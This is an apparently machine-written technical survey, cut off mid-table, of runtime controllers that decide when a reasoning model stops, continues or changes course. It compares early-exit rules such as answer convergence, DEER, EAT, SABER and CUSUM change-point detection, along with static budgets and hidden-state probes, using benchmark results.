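# Runtime controllers that decide when a language model continues, stops, refuses or changes course

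## What a runtime controller is and where it sits in the generation loop

A runtime controller is a rule or a small trained module that works inside a language model's generation loop. As the model writes, the controller reads signals from the unfinished text and decides whether the model continues, stops, refuses or changes course. The model it governs is called the controlled model, and its weights usually stay unchanged.

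Developers build controllers to save computation or to improve safety. Models that reason at length often continue well after they have an answer, which wastes computation. A reply can also turn harmful half-way through, and a check on the user's request alone may miss it. Both kinds of controller make repeated decisions on incomplete text, so they share a design and many failures. Most experiments use open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and the results may not carry over to other tasks.

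### How a model writes, and how its reasoning ends

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To choose the next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for each position in the text, and this list is the hidden state. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, give the last step as

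p(next token) = softmax(W · h)

where h is the hidden state from the final layer, W is a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These are the next-token probabilities. The software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random, and a setting called temperature governs how often the draw lands on an unlikely token. The new token joins the text, and the cycle repeats.

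*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace in which it works through the question step by step. The trace typically ends when the model generates an explicit end-of-thinking marker, as *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes, and the model then writes its final answer. The model stops thinking by selecting this marker from the same next-token distribution as any other token. Outside software can therefore easily intervene by inserting the marker early, or by blocking it when the model would otherwise produce it.

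### The loop, step by step

A controller interrupts this process at checkpoints. One pass through the loop runs as follows:

1. The controlled model generates text until it reaches a checkpoint, such as a paragraph break or a fixed number of tokens.
2. The controller reads its signals. These may be the text itself, the next-token probabilities, the hidden states, or a provisional answer, meaning the answer that the model gives when the software cuts its reasoning at that point and asks it to conclude.
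3. The controller picks an action, for instance by comparing a score with a threshold.
4. Generation resumes from where it paused, possibly under new settings or after an inserted instruction, or it ends.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCRAT*, describe a controller that follows this scheme closely. Every trace starts with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens. At natural boundaries such as sentence endings, a small neural network uses features of the decoding process and the current settings to assign a probability to each available pair of temperature and token limit. It then selects a pair, which applies until the next boundary. If the new limit is lower than the number of reasoning tokens already generated, the reasoning ends there. The network does not read hidden states, so the same controller can work with different models. Controllers that read hidden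 states need access to the model's internals, which many commercial interfaces do not offer.

Luo and colleagues argue for waiting until a boundary because switching settings at every token makes generation unstable, and a cut in the middle of a thought can cause an abrupt jump from reasoning to answer. But when checkpoints are far apart, the controller cannot act on anything that happens between them.

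### The actions and their errors

A controller can let the model continue, stop it, end the exchange without an answer, or redirect the model. The table splits ending without an answer into abstaining and refusing, because they happen for different reasons and go wrong in different ways.

| Action | What happens next | The error it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The model writes on, unchanged, to the next checkpoint | Stopping too late, which wastes tokens or lets the trace drift away from a correct answer; in safety use, missing a harmful reply |
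| Stop (early exit) | The reasoning ends and the model gives its current answer | Stopping too early, with a wrong answer that more reasoning would have corrected |
| Abstain | Generation ends without an answer because a correct one looks unlikely; a fallback such as another model or a human may take over | Giving up on a question that the model would have answered correctly |
| Refuse | Generation ends because the controller classes the content as harmful or not permitted | Refusing a harmless request |
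| Redirect | Generation goes on with a different course or scope, for instance after an inserted instruction | Diverting a correct line of reasoning |

When the aim is to save computation, a mistaken "stop" is usually worse than a mistaken "continue", because it is final, whereas a mistaken "continue" wastes one segment of text before the controller can decide again at the next checkpoint. For safety, a mistaken "continue" can be worse, because nobody can take back harmful text that has already reached the user.

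The risk of a wrong stop grows with the number of checkpoints. If a controller has a 1% chance of stopping wrongly at each checkpoint, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong stop in a trace with 50 checkpoints is about 40%. Real errors tend to cluster on the same difficult questions, so the true figure would probably be lower, but accuracy per checkpoint is still a poor guide to accuracy per question.

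*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model that nearly stopped too early. Asked to count the letter r in "raspberry", the model counted two and was about to end its reasoning. The software blocked the end-of-thinking marker and added the word "Wait". The model then reread the question, counted again and reached three. A controller that accepted the first stated answer would have returned two.

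Redirection is the least clearly defined of these categories. Luo and colleagues claim that a controller working within a single trace can adjust only two things, the shape of the next-token distribution and whether generation continues. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) inserts instructions to make reasoning more concise. This fits the scheme only loosely, because an inserted instruction works by changing the text on which the distribution depends. The difference matters when building a controller because an instruction stays in the context and can affect everything after it, while a temperature setting can be returned to its old value.

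### Overthinking

The case for controllers that save computation rests mostly on overthinking, the tendency of reasoning models to keep writing after they have reached the right answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, a paper from Beihang University and ByteDance, measured it with a simple quantity, the ratio of the first correct step:

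ratio = (number of the step where the correct answer first appears) ÷ (total number of steps)

A ratio of 1 means that the correct answer first appeared in the last step. The researchers ran three open models on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems, and split each response into steps at the line breaks. The first model had 1.5 billion parameters and was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the second was DeepScaleR, a further-trained version of the first, and the third was Qwen3-8B. For all three, more than half of the correct responses continued for at least one step after first reaching the correct answer. In one case, the model reached its answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452, nearly half of the response. DeepScaleR and Qwen3-8B did not do substantially better than the first model.

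The "more than half" figure counts every correct response with anything after the first correct step, whether that is a single closing line or a page of rechecking. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* makes a stronger claim than this count supports when it places the correct solution "well before the end" in more than half of the correctly answered problems.

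The ratio is computed in hindsight, with an answer key. A controller has to decide during generation, when it cannot look up whether a confident answer is correct. A check that changed nothing may also still have been worth making, as the raspberry example suggests. The measurement therefore shows that the traces could be shorter, but not how much a controller could shorten them.

Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that models carry a usable signal for when to stop reasoning. Their search procedure keeps several candidate traces, ranks them by the average log-probability of their tokens, and accepts a trace once the end-of-thinking marker appears among the likely next tokens. On 100 problems from MATH-500, with a 7-billion-parameter model and four candidates, this gave 92% accuracy at an average of 2,609 tokens, against 84% and 3,419 tokens for ordinary random sampling. As the search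 widened, the marker consistently ranked first among the candidate tokens when it appeared. Their method, SAGE, builds on this result and extends traces by whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens.

This is encouraging, but a hundred problems is a small sample, and the search can compare rival traces, while a controller normally has only one. The comparison also mixes two effects, since choosing a better trace and ending a given trace sooner can both shorten the output. The same problem affects a result that Huang and colleagues cite from Shrivastava and colleagues. On AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, the longer responses were more likely to be wrong in 72% of the problems for which a model produced both right and wrong answers. A model probably writes more when its reasoning has gone wrong, and cutting its trace short would not give it the right answer.

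### Budgets, effort settings and models that regulate themselves

Three other ways of limiting reasoning resemble a controller from the outside. The simplest is a static budget, which sets the same token limit for every question. In Muennighoff and colleagues' version, the software counts tokens, appends the end-of-thinking marker at the limit regardless of what the trace contains, and may add "Final Answer:" to prompt a reply. A static budget can still perform competitively with a controller, particularly if its designer chooses the limit on labelled examples to keep the loss of accuracy within a stated bound.

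A user or an application chooses an effort setting before generation starts. These settings are now a normal product feature. Raschka, writing in July 2026, counts three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, each with roughly five or six effort settings. An application may choose a different setting for each question, but it makes that choice from how the question looks in advance and cannot adjust it when an apparently easy problem turns out to be hard. AutoCRAT also adjusts a token budget, but it counts as a controller because it revises that budget as the trace unfolds.

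The third case, a model trained to regulate the length of its own reasoning, is closer to a runtime controller because the model does respond to its trace. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) rewarded reasoning by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. Averaged over four sets of science, commonsense, arithmetic and logic questions, their version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote 146 tokens per answer, compared with 215 for a version trained by a standard method, which uses correct reasoning regardless of length. Accuracy was about the same (63.5% and 61.9%, with overlapping error margins).

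Huang and colleagues similarly used their search procedure to produce two of every eight training responses. On MATH-500, one 7-billion-parameter model's output fell from 3,871 to 2,141 tokens while its accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0%. But on AIME 2025, one version of the training cut Qwen3-8B's output from 18,342 to 9,183 tokens and its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.0%, although The Decoder reported that saving as having no loss.

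A model trained to stop early has its stopping rule in its weights, where an operator cannot readily inspect or replace it. A controller is a separate component, typically with a threshold that the operator can change quickly, but it adds complexity and some computation. The two can work together, though they save computation by cutting much of the same unnecessary text. After the training by Huang and colleagues, far fewer responses continued past the first correct step. A controller that performs well on a long-winded model may therefore save little on one already trained to be brief.

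### Where the idea comes from

The underlying question is older than language models. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated it in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), metareasoning being reasoning about which reasoning to do. Their central quantity is the value of computation, which De Sabbata and colleagues write, in slightly different notation, as

VOC(c, b) = E( max U(a′ | b′) − max U(a | b) ) − cost(c)

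Here b is an agent's current beliefs and b′ is its beliefs after it performs the computation c. U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a under beliefs b, the maximum is taken over the available actions, and E is the average over the computation's possible results. The agent performs the computation with the highest value and stops thinking when none has a positive value. Suppose a model's current answer has an 80% chance of being right, and another paragraph of reasoning would raise that to 83% on average. The paragraph is worth writing only if it costs less than 3% of what a correct answer is worth.

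That calculation covers only the next step, so it can undervalue a paragraph that achieves nothing alone but is the first half of a solution. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a fuller definition, which includes the benefit of continuing optimally afterwards and the computation this takes. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that the optimal solution is intractable, and that perfect metareasoning can do worse than none once the effort of deciding is counted. Practical controllers therefore use signals that take little computation to obtain.

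Graves (2016) applied the idea to neural networks in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adding a halting unit that let a network learn how many steps to take on each input, with a penalty for time. He found the network's behaviour quite sensitive to the size of that penalty, which he had to choose by hand. *BranchyNet* (2017) let easy inputs leave a network through side branches before the last layer, for a speed-up of two to six times. Schuster and colleagues used early exit in language models by letting a token skip the remaining layers once a confidence score passes a threshold. Their method reduces the number of layers computed for each token, whereas early exit from reasoning reduces the number of tokens generated.

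In January 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues moved the intervention to the reasoning trace and called it budget forcing. They could cap the reasoning, or prolong it by blocking the end-of-thinking marker and appending "Wait". Prolonging it raised their 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The gains flattened by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* later replaced the word with a trained token, which did better than "Wait" where "Wait" already helped but brought no significant benefit elsewhere.

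## Reading the output: rules that stop when the answer looks settled

Most controllers that read only the output ask the model for a provisional answer at every checkpoint and end the reasoning when that answer has a high probability or has stopped changing. They rarely need training. Their common weakness is that they can stop on a wrong answer because it looks settled.

### Asking for a provisional answer

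The request must not disturb the reasoning, so the software makes it on a copy. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, use this procedure:

1. Copy the question and the first B tokens of the reasoning trace.
2. Close the copied reasoning with the end-of-thinking marker and append "Final answer:".
3. Let the model write greedily, always taking the most probable token, until the first line break after some text, or for 48 tokens at most.
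4. Pass the answer, and its token probabilities if needed, to the stopping rule.
5. If the rule fires, return the answer. Otherwise discard the copy and resume the original trace at token B + 1.

The wording varies between systems. In *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) append "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box. They consider the exact phrasing unimportant.

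The length of the reply matters more. When Dong and colleagues cut it at the first line break, it averaged between 4.3 and 11.0 tokens, depending on the model and task. Without the cut, some models added explanations and the average reached 42.6 tokens. Each request also needs the trace so far as input. A serving engine that caches its earlier computations can branch from them with little extra work, but an interface without a cache may charge for the whole trace again.

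A provisional answer can also understate what the model can do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote traces averaging only 153 tokens and worked out much of the solution in the response that followed. Its own responses were right 79.0% of the time, but accuracy was 66.0% when Dong and colleagues asked for a bare answer at the end of the same complete traces. Anyone building a controller should make this comparison first, because otherwise they could mistake the effect of the answer format for an effect of stopping.

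### Waiting for the answer to repeat

The most direct sign that an answer has settled is that it stays the same. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, request an answer at sentence boundaries and stop after a fixed number of consecutive chunks give the same one. Fu and colleagues' serving system, Dynasor, uses a more flexible measure from a family they call Certaindex. For a single trace it is the share of recent answers that match the current one:

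C_i = (1/w) · Σ 1[y_j = y_i], summed over the last w checkpoints

Here y_j is the provisional answer at checkpoint j, and the bracketed term is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Reasoning ends when C_i reaches a threshold τ. With τ = 1 the rule requires w equal answers in a row, while a lower value allows an occasional mismatch. Dynasor also ignores any answer that contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm".

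One trace recorded by Dong and colleagues shows how much depends on the number of repeats. They told Qwen3-32B that the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asked for Allen's age in ten years. Allen is 99 now, so the correct answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and its provisional answers along the way were:

| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
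|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that requires two equal answers stops at 128 tokens and returns 99. This is Allen's age today, so the model had solved half of the problem and repeated the intermediate result. A rule that requires three equal answers returns 109, but only at 1,024 tokens. Each request costs four or five tokens, and once these are counted the saving almost disappears:

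| Rule | Stops at | Answer | Tokens generated (approximate) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal answers | 128 | 99 (wrong) | 136 | 87% |
| Two equal answers, ignoring the one at 0 | 768 | 109 | 792 | 26% |
| Three equal answers | 1,024 | 109 | 1,057 | under 1% |
| Static budget of 512 tokens | 512 | 109 | 517 | 51% |
| Full reasoning | 1,060 | 109 | 1,065 | none |

The static budget looks best here only because 512 tokens happens to be the right length. With a budget of 384 tokens, the answer would have been 119. It's sensible to ignore the answer given before any reasoning, since it is a guess, but that's easy to recommend after seeing the trace.

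A rule that requires k equal answers must wait another k − 1 checkpoints after the right answer first appears, which in this trace meant 512 extra tokens for k = 3. Placing the checkpoints closer together shortens the wait, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence because less reasoning separates one answer from the next. This trace has no answer at token 64, but if there had been one and it had also been 99, a rule requiring three equal answers at 64-token intervals, the spacing that Fu and colleagues give as an example, would have stopped at token 128 with the same mistake.

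Stopping early could still save many tokens. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, Fu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of about 2,700 tokens, although it could typically give the correct answer after 830. A rule that waits for repeated answers captures only part of this saving. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Dynasor that required three equal answers before stopping. Across five mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-14B generated 86.3% of its usual tokens, and its average accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for full reasoning.

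Fu and colleagues observed that answers tend to stabilise whether or not they are correct. They also argue mathematically that, as the run of equal answers grows, the answer converges to the one full reasoning would have produced. Matching that answer is the right target for saving computation, since stopping early on a wrong answer loses no accuracy if the model would have ended with it anyway. But a stable answer can still be wrong, and because the argument concerns long runs, it gives little assurance about a run of two or three.

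### Stopping on one confident answer

Waiting for repeats delays every exit, including those on easy questions. Yang and colleagues' method, DEER, can stop at the first provisional answer if the model assigns it a high enough probability. Its checkpoints are the places where the model writes "Wait", a word that often marks a switch from one line of thought to another. The software replaces the word with a request for an answer and computes

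C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p_t is the highest next-token probability at position t of the answer and n is the answer's length. This is a geometric mean. If C exceeds 0.95, the reasoning ends. If not, the model returns to the point of the interruption and continues.

Taking the n-th root keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they have more tokens, but it can also hide one doubtful token. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.999 and one with 0.65. The score is about 0.957, so the rule stops, even though the model gave more than a third of the probability at that position to other tokens. If that token is a digit of the result, an error there makes the whole answer wrong.

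Yang and colleagues tested DEER on open-weight models and limited each response to 16,384 tokens in most experiments. The results below include GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, DEER | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 87.4% | 89.8% | 3,858 | 2,143 |
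| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 41.7% | 49.2% | 13,765 | 9,839 |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 93.8% | 94.0% | 4,508 | 3,074 |
| Qwen3-14B | GPQA Diamond | 60.1% | 57.6% | 7,339 | 2,898 |

The savings are substantial, but I don't expect the accuracy gains to hold in every setting, because they may be partly due to the token limit.

A trace that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, full reasoning got stuck in a loop of checking and never answered, while DEER stopped at the correct result. *SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) later tested DEER on the same 7-billion-parameter model. DEER and full reasoning both scored 90.4% on MATH-500, and DEER scored slightly lower over the paper's wider set of benchmarks (66.7% against 67.8%). *SABER* presents a rival method, but its results are a reason to treat DEER's higher accuracy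 as uncertain.

The rule also makes mistakes that don't show up in average accuracy. On MATH-500, with the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model, DEER stopped early on 87.6% of the questions and was right on 93.4% of those, so it gave a wrong early answer on nearly 6% of all questions. Full reasoning would have failed on some of these too. Overall accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.6% because stopping early also gave correct answers to other questions that full reasoning would have gotten wrong.

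Yang and colleagues found little difference between confidence thresholds from 0.90 to 0.97 on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. However, they had to lower the threshold for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, whose confidence stayed low throughout.

According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models, by contrast, tend to be overconfident, so DEER's original setup adds a second condition: after the provisional answer, the model must itself produce the end-of-thinking marker. On MATH-500, a version that used only the marker was more accurate than one that used only confidence. DEER's results on Qwen3 may therefore depend substantially on the extra check.

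Confidence also becomes harder to interpret as a trace grows. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports that correct traces reach high confidence early, while confidence on incorrect traces fluctuates. But average confidence also rises on incorrect traces, and confidence in the early steps distinguishes the two groups better than confidence in later steps. A fixed threshold can therefore accept a wrong answer late in a trace when it would have rejected the same answer earlier.

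### Tracking changes in uncertainty

Several rules use the change in the signal across checkpoints instead of its level at one checkpoint. The simplest is Confidence Leaps, by Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), which stops when the probability of the provisional answer rises abruptly. A basic version would compare the increase since the previous checkpoint, C_i − C_{i−1}, with a threshold. Such a rule can fail to stop on an easy question if confidence starts too high to jump.

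Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, avoid generating an answer at all. Their signal, EAT, is the entropy of the next token after the software appends an end-of-thinking marker to the trace:

EAT = −Σ p_v · log p_v, summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues also add "Final answer:" after the marker. At each paragraph break they update a running mean M and a running variance V:

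M ← (1 − α) · M + α · EAT

V ← (1 − α) · V + α · (EAT − M)²

The reasoning ends when V, after a correction for starting both at zero, falls below a threshold δ. They found that α ≈ 0.2 works well for most problems. This value makes V roughly the variance over the last five checkpoints.

This test takes many checkpoints to stop the reasoning after a sudden drop in entropy. Suppose M is 1.0, V is close to zero, and the entropy drops to 0.5 because the model has found the answer. M becomes 0.9 and V jumps to 0.032. Even if later readings added nothing to V, it would shrink by only a fifth at each checkpoint and take 16 more checkpoints to fall below 0.001. The test also measures whether the entropy is steady, not whether the model is certain, so in principle an entropy that stays high and flat would end the reasoning too.

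Each EAT reading takes about as much compute as generating one token. On MATH-500 with an 8-billion-parameter model, EAT performed about as well as a confidence score computed from five answer tokens, with a fifth of the compute. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, it used 12–22% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues mainly compare EAT with fixed token limits, and a saving against those is harder to achieve than the same saving against full reasoning.

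A single token can be a poor guide to a longer answer. In the ages example, 112, 119 and 109 all begin with 1, so a model that writes numbers digit by digit could be confident in the first token while its answer was still changing. Wang and colleagues expect EAT to be less informative for tasks such as programming, where a long output follows the marker.

They also report that on GPQA Diamond, when a model could not solve a question, V often stayed above the threshold and the model used its whole budget. Their main GPQA results include only questions that the model eventually answered correctly in more than 80% of samples. An operator cannot select questions this way in advance, so those results overstate the saving on ordinary traffic.

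Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat the problem as change-point detection, the task of noticing when a series of measurements starts to follow a different distribution. At each checkpoint they request an answer and average the entropy over its tokens, which gives H_i. The rule needs two distributions estimated beforehand, f₀ for entropy while the model is still exploring and f₁ for entropy after it has settled. It then accumulates evidence with a method known as CUSUM:

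Z_i = log( f₁(H_i) / f₀(H_i) )

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + Z_i), starting from S₀ = 0

Reasoning stops when the running total S_i reaches a threshold h. Low entropy readings raise the total and high ones lower it, so a single low reading need not trigger a stop. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long period of exploration does not build up a deficit that would delay stopping later.

The theory helps in choosing h. If the entropy never settled, the expected number of checkpoints before a false stop would be at least e^h, or about 148 for h = 5. This classical result assumes independent readings. Successive checkpoints in one trace are not independent, but Xu and colleagues argue that the method tolerates this. More importantly, the guarantee covers only false stops, meaning stops before the entropy has settled, and not whether the answer is right. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, accuracy was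 below 20% before the transition and above 60% after it, so many settled answers could still be wrong.

Across three models, the transition came later on harder problems, at 30–34% of the way through the trace on easy ones and 52–56% on hard ones. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, the rule averaged 63.06% accuracy with 11.1% fewer tokens, while DEER scored 59.78% and Dynasor 58.70%. The small reduction in tokens is consistent with the late transitions on hard questions.

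### Testing the answer by casting doubt on it

SABER, the method of Cheng and colleagues, tries to find out at a single checkpoint whether an answer is stable. When the model writes "Wait", the software makes two copies of the trace. One continues with a neutral request to summarise and answer. The other continues with a statement that the previous reasoning was incorrect, followed by a request for the corrected answer. The model samples several answers in each branch, and the controller computes two quantities:

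SC = Σ min(n(a), d(a)) / Σ max(n(a), d(a)), summed over every answer a that appears

CS = exp(−γ · |difference in average confidence between the branches|)

Here n(a) and d(a) count how often answer a appears in the neutral and the doubting branch. SC measures whether the branches agree on the answers, and CS measures whether the doubt changes the model's confidence. Cheng and colleagues compute this confidence with the same geometric mean as DEER and set γ to 3. The reasoning ends when the final score, α · SC + (1 − α) · CS, exceeds 0.90 or 0.95, depending on the model.

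Suppose each branch produces four answers. The neutral branch gives 109 every time, and the doubting branch gives 109 three times and 99 once. SC is then 3/5. Even if confidence does not change, the score with α = 0.5 is only 0.8, so one differing answer is enough to keep the reasoning going.

With Qwen3-8B, SABER used 60.2% of the tokens of full reasoning and averaged 76.0% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for full reasoning. Dynasor used 74.3% of the tokens in the same tests and scored 72.4%, a much worse result than it had in Yang and colleagues' experiments. On the combined AIME 2024 and 2025 problems, however, SABER lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 60.5% to 58.8%.

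The choice of α also makes the main results look better. On both GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, they match the results for whichever α scored highest on that benchmark. With the α used for GSM8K, Qwen3-8B would have scored 58.4% on OlympiadBench instead of 61.5%, slightly below the 59.0% of full reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the two parts of the score separately. A rule based only on agreement could stop on consistent but wrong answers, and one based only on steady confidence could stop on a stable but incorrect line of reasoning. Both versions lost accuracy on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. Combining the two parts helped, but a mistake that persists after an error is suggested will still pass both tests.

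### Counting kinds of reasoning steps

A controller can also ignore the answer until it has decided to stop. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2025), in *Step-Tagging*, divide the trace into paragraphs, merge the very short ones, and use a small text classifier to label each step. Their 13 labels include restating the problem, exploration and verification. The rule counts one chosen type of step and continues while

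number of steps of that type ≤ δ

For example, if the chosen type is verification and δ = 2, the third verification step ends the reasoning. The software then prompts the model for a final answer of at most 100 tokens.

Belkhiter and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, GSM8K, AIME, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. They report 20–50% fewer tokens at comparable accuracy. An operator can easily understand why a rule that counts verification steps stopped the model, which is harder with an entropy threshold. But the count does not show whether the verification succeeded, and a model that has just found an error may be the one that most needs another step.

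The experiments applied the rule to traces the models had already completed, so the token savings do not directly measure response time. Belkhiter and colleagues also calibrate the limits to the model and to the problem's difficulty, which a live service may not know when a question arrives.

### What access each rule needs

All of these rules need a readable reasoning trace and some way to end it and obtain an answer. Belkhiter and colleagues excluded closed models such as OpenAI's o3 because they show summaries instead of the raw trace. Beyond that, the requirements differ:

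| Rule | What it reads | Extra generation at a checkpoint | What the designer must set or fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer convergence, Dynasor | Text of the provisional answers | One short answer | Number of repeats, or window and threshold |
| DEER | Highest probability at each answer token | One short answer | Confidence threshold |
| Confidence Leaps | Probability of the answer | One short answer | Size of the jump |
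| EAT | Full probabilities for one token | About one token's worth of computation | α and δ |
| Change-point detection | Full probabilities for each answer token | One short answer | Two entropy distributions and h |
| SABER | Text and probabilities of sampled answers | Several short answers in two branches | α, γ and a threshold |
| Step-Tagging | Text of the trace | None, apart from running the classifier | Classifier, step type and limit |

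EAT can work without the controlled model's probabilities by using those of a second model. Wang and colleagues fed the trace of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used the small model's entropy to decide when to stop the large one. They also used a local 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to monitor Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose interface exposed its reasoning. This saved at least a minute on each of the three AIME 2025 questions shown, and the local computation was fast enough to run while the next piece of text was arriving. These examples show that the arrangement is technically feasible, but three questions are too few to judge its accuracy.

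None of the rules in the table reads the controlled model's hidden states, which may carry information about correctness that the output does not show.

### Confident errors and the fixed limit

Dong and colleagues compared four of these signals under the same conditions: confidence, entropy, repeated answers and a jump in confidence. They tested 15 combinations of four open-weight models and five benchmarks. For each rule, they used labelled questions to choose a threshold meant to keep the lost-correct risk below 5%. This risk is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with full reasoning but not in the controlled run.

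Choosing among the four signals saved fewer tokens than a static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the repeated-answer rule alone saved fewer in 14. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the four signals together saved 8.1% of the tokens, compared with 13.7% for the static budget. One exception was Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, where the signals saved 38.5% and the budget saved 33.6%.

This happens because the rule occasionally stops on a confident wrong answer to a question that full reasoning would have answered correctly. To keep such errors below 5%, the designer must set a strict threshold, which lets few questions stop early. A static budget shortens every long trace, including those that would have ended in a wrong answer anyway. The extra tokens used to ask for answers are not the cause, since with a cache, requests at every checkpoint added only 0.8–7.2% to the reasoning tokens.

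The comparison puts the signals at some disadvantage. Testing four at once requires stronger statistical evidence for each, and Dong and colleagues used their own checkpoints, which are thousands of tokens apart late in the trace. They also used the entropy itself, whereas EAT uses its moving variance. Wang and colleagues found that EAT did better than fixed limits when they judged by average accuracy and set no limit on lost questions. Since the ranking can change with the test, a designer considering any of these rules should first try a static budget on the same questions.

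## Reading the hidden states: training a classifier to say when to stop

A controller can pass the model's hidden states to a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise when the reasoning can stop. The model computes these states anyway, so reading them requires no extra text, unlike a provisional answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that each check therefore takes relatively little compute, but that the signal depends on how well the probe carries over to other models and tasks.

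The approach grew out of research on whether models represent the correctness of their own work. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues probed hidden states for signs that an intermediate answer was correct. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as aimed mainly at understanding the model's internals. Its own probe, built for stopping, checks whether the model has reached the answer it will eventually give, right or wrong.

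### How to build a probe

1. Collect traces. Run the controlled model on training questions and store each full trace with its final answer.
2. Label them. Mark each position in the trace according to whether the reasoning could have stopped there.
3. Extract the hidden states at the labelled positions, from one layer or several.
4. Fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the hidden states, and check it on questions kept out of training.
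5. Choose a firing rule, which sets how high the classifier's output must be, and for how long, before the reasoning ends.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which looks at one position:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that reading one position was not enough. They trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would choose on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU multiple-choice benchmark. Averaged over the whole trace, a linear probe was right 31.9% of the time, barely better than a control trained on random labels (28.2%). An attention probe, which combines many positions, was right 88.0% of the time.

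Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use a version that builds its summary c as follows:

α_j = exp(u · h_j) / Σ exp(u · h_k)

c = Σ α_j · V h_j

V is a learned matrix, and the learned vector u determines how much weight each position gets. A sentence in which the model worked something out can therefore count heavily even after several sentences of routine checking. Scalena and colleagues limit both sums to a window of recent sentences so the probe can run during generation. They also give the classifier the current sentence separately.

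Nagle and colleagues use a larger probe made of a copy of the model's last layer with a small output layer on top. Versions without the copied layer scored 10–17% lower on a validation measure that counts both labels equally.

### Choosing the label

The label is the main design decision because it determines what a high output means. Suppose that the correct answer to a question is 18, and that the model passes through 18 but ends with 20. Three plausible labels then disagree:

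| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 12 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Is the current answer correct? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the final answer arrived? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is this the exact stopping point? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

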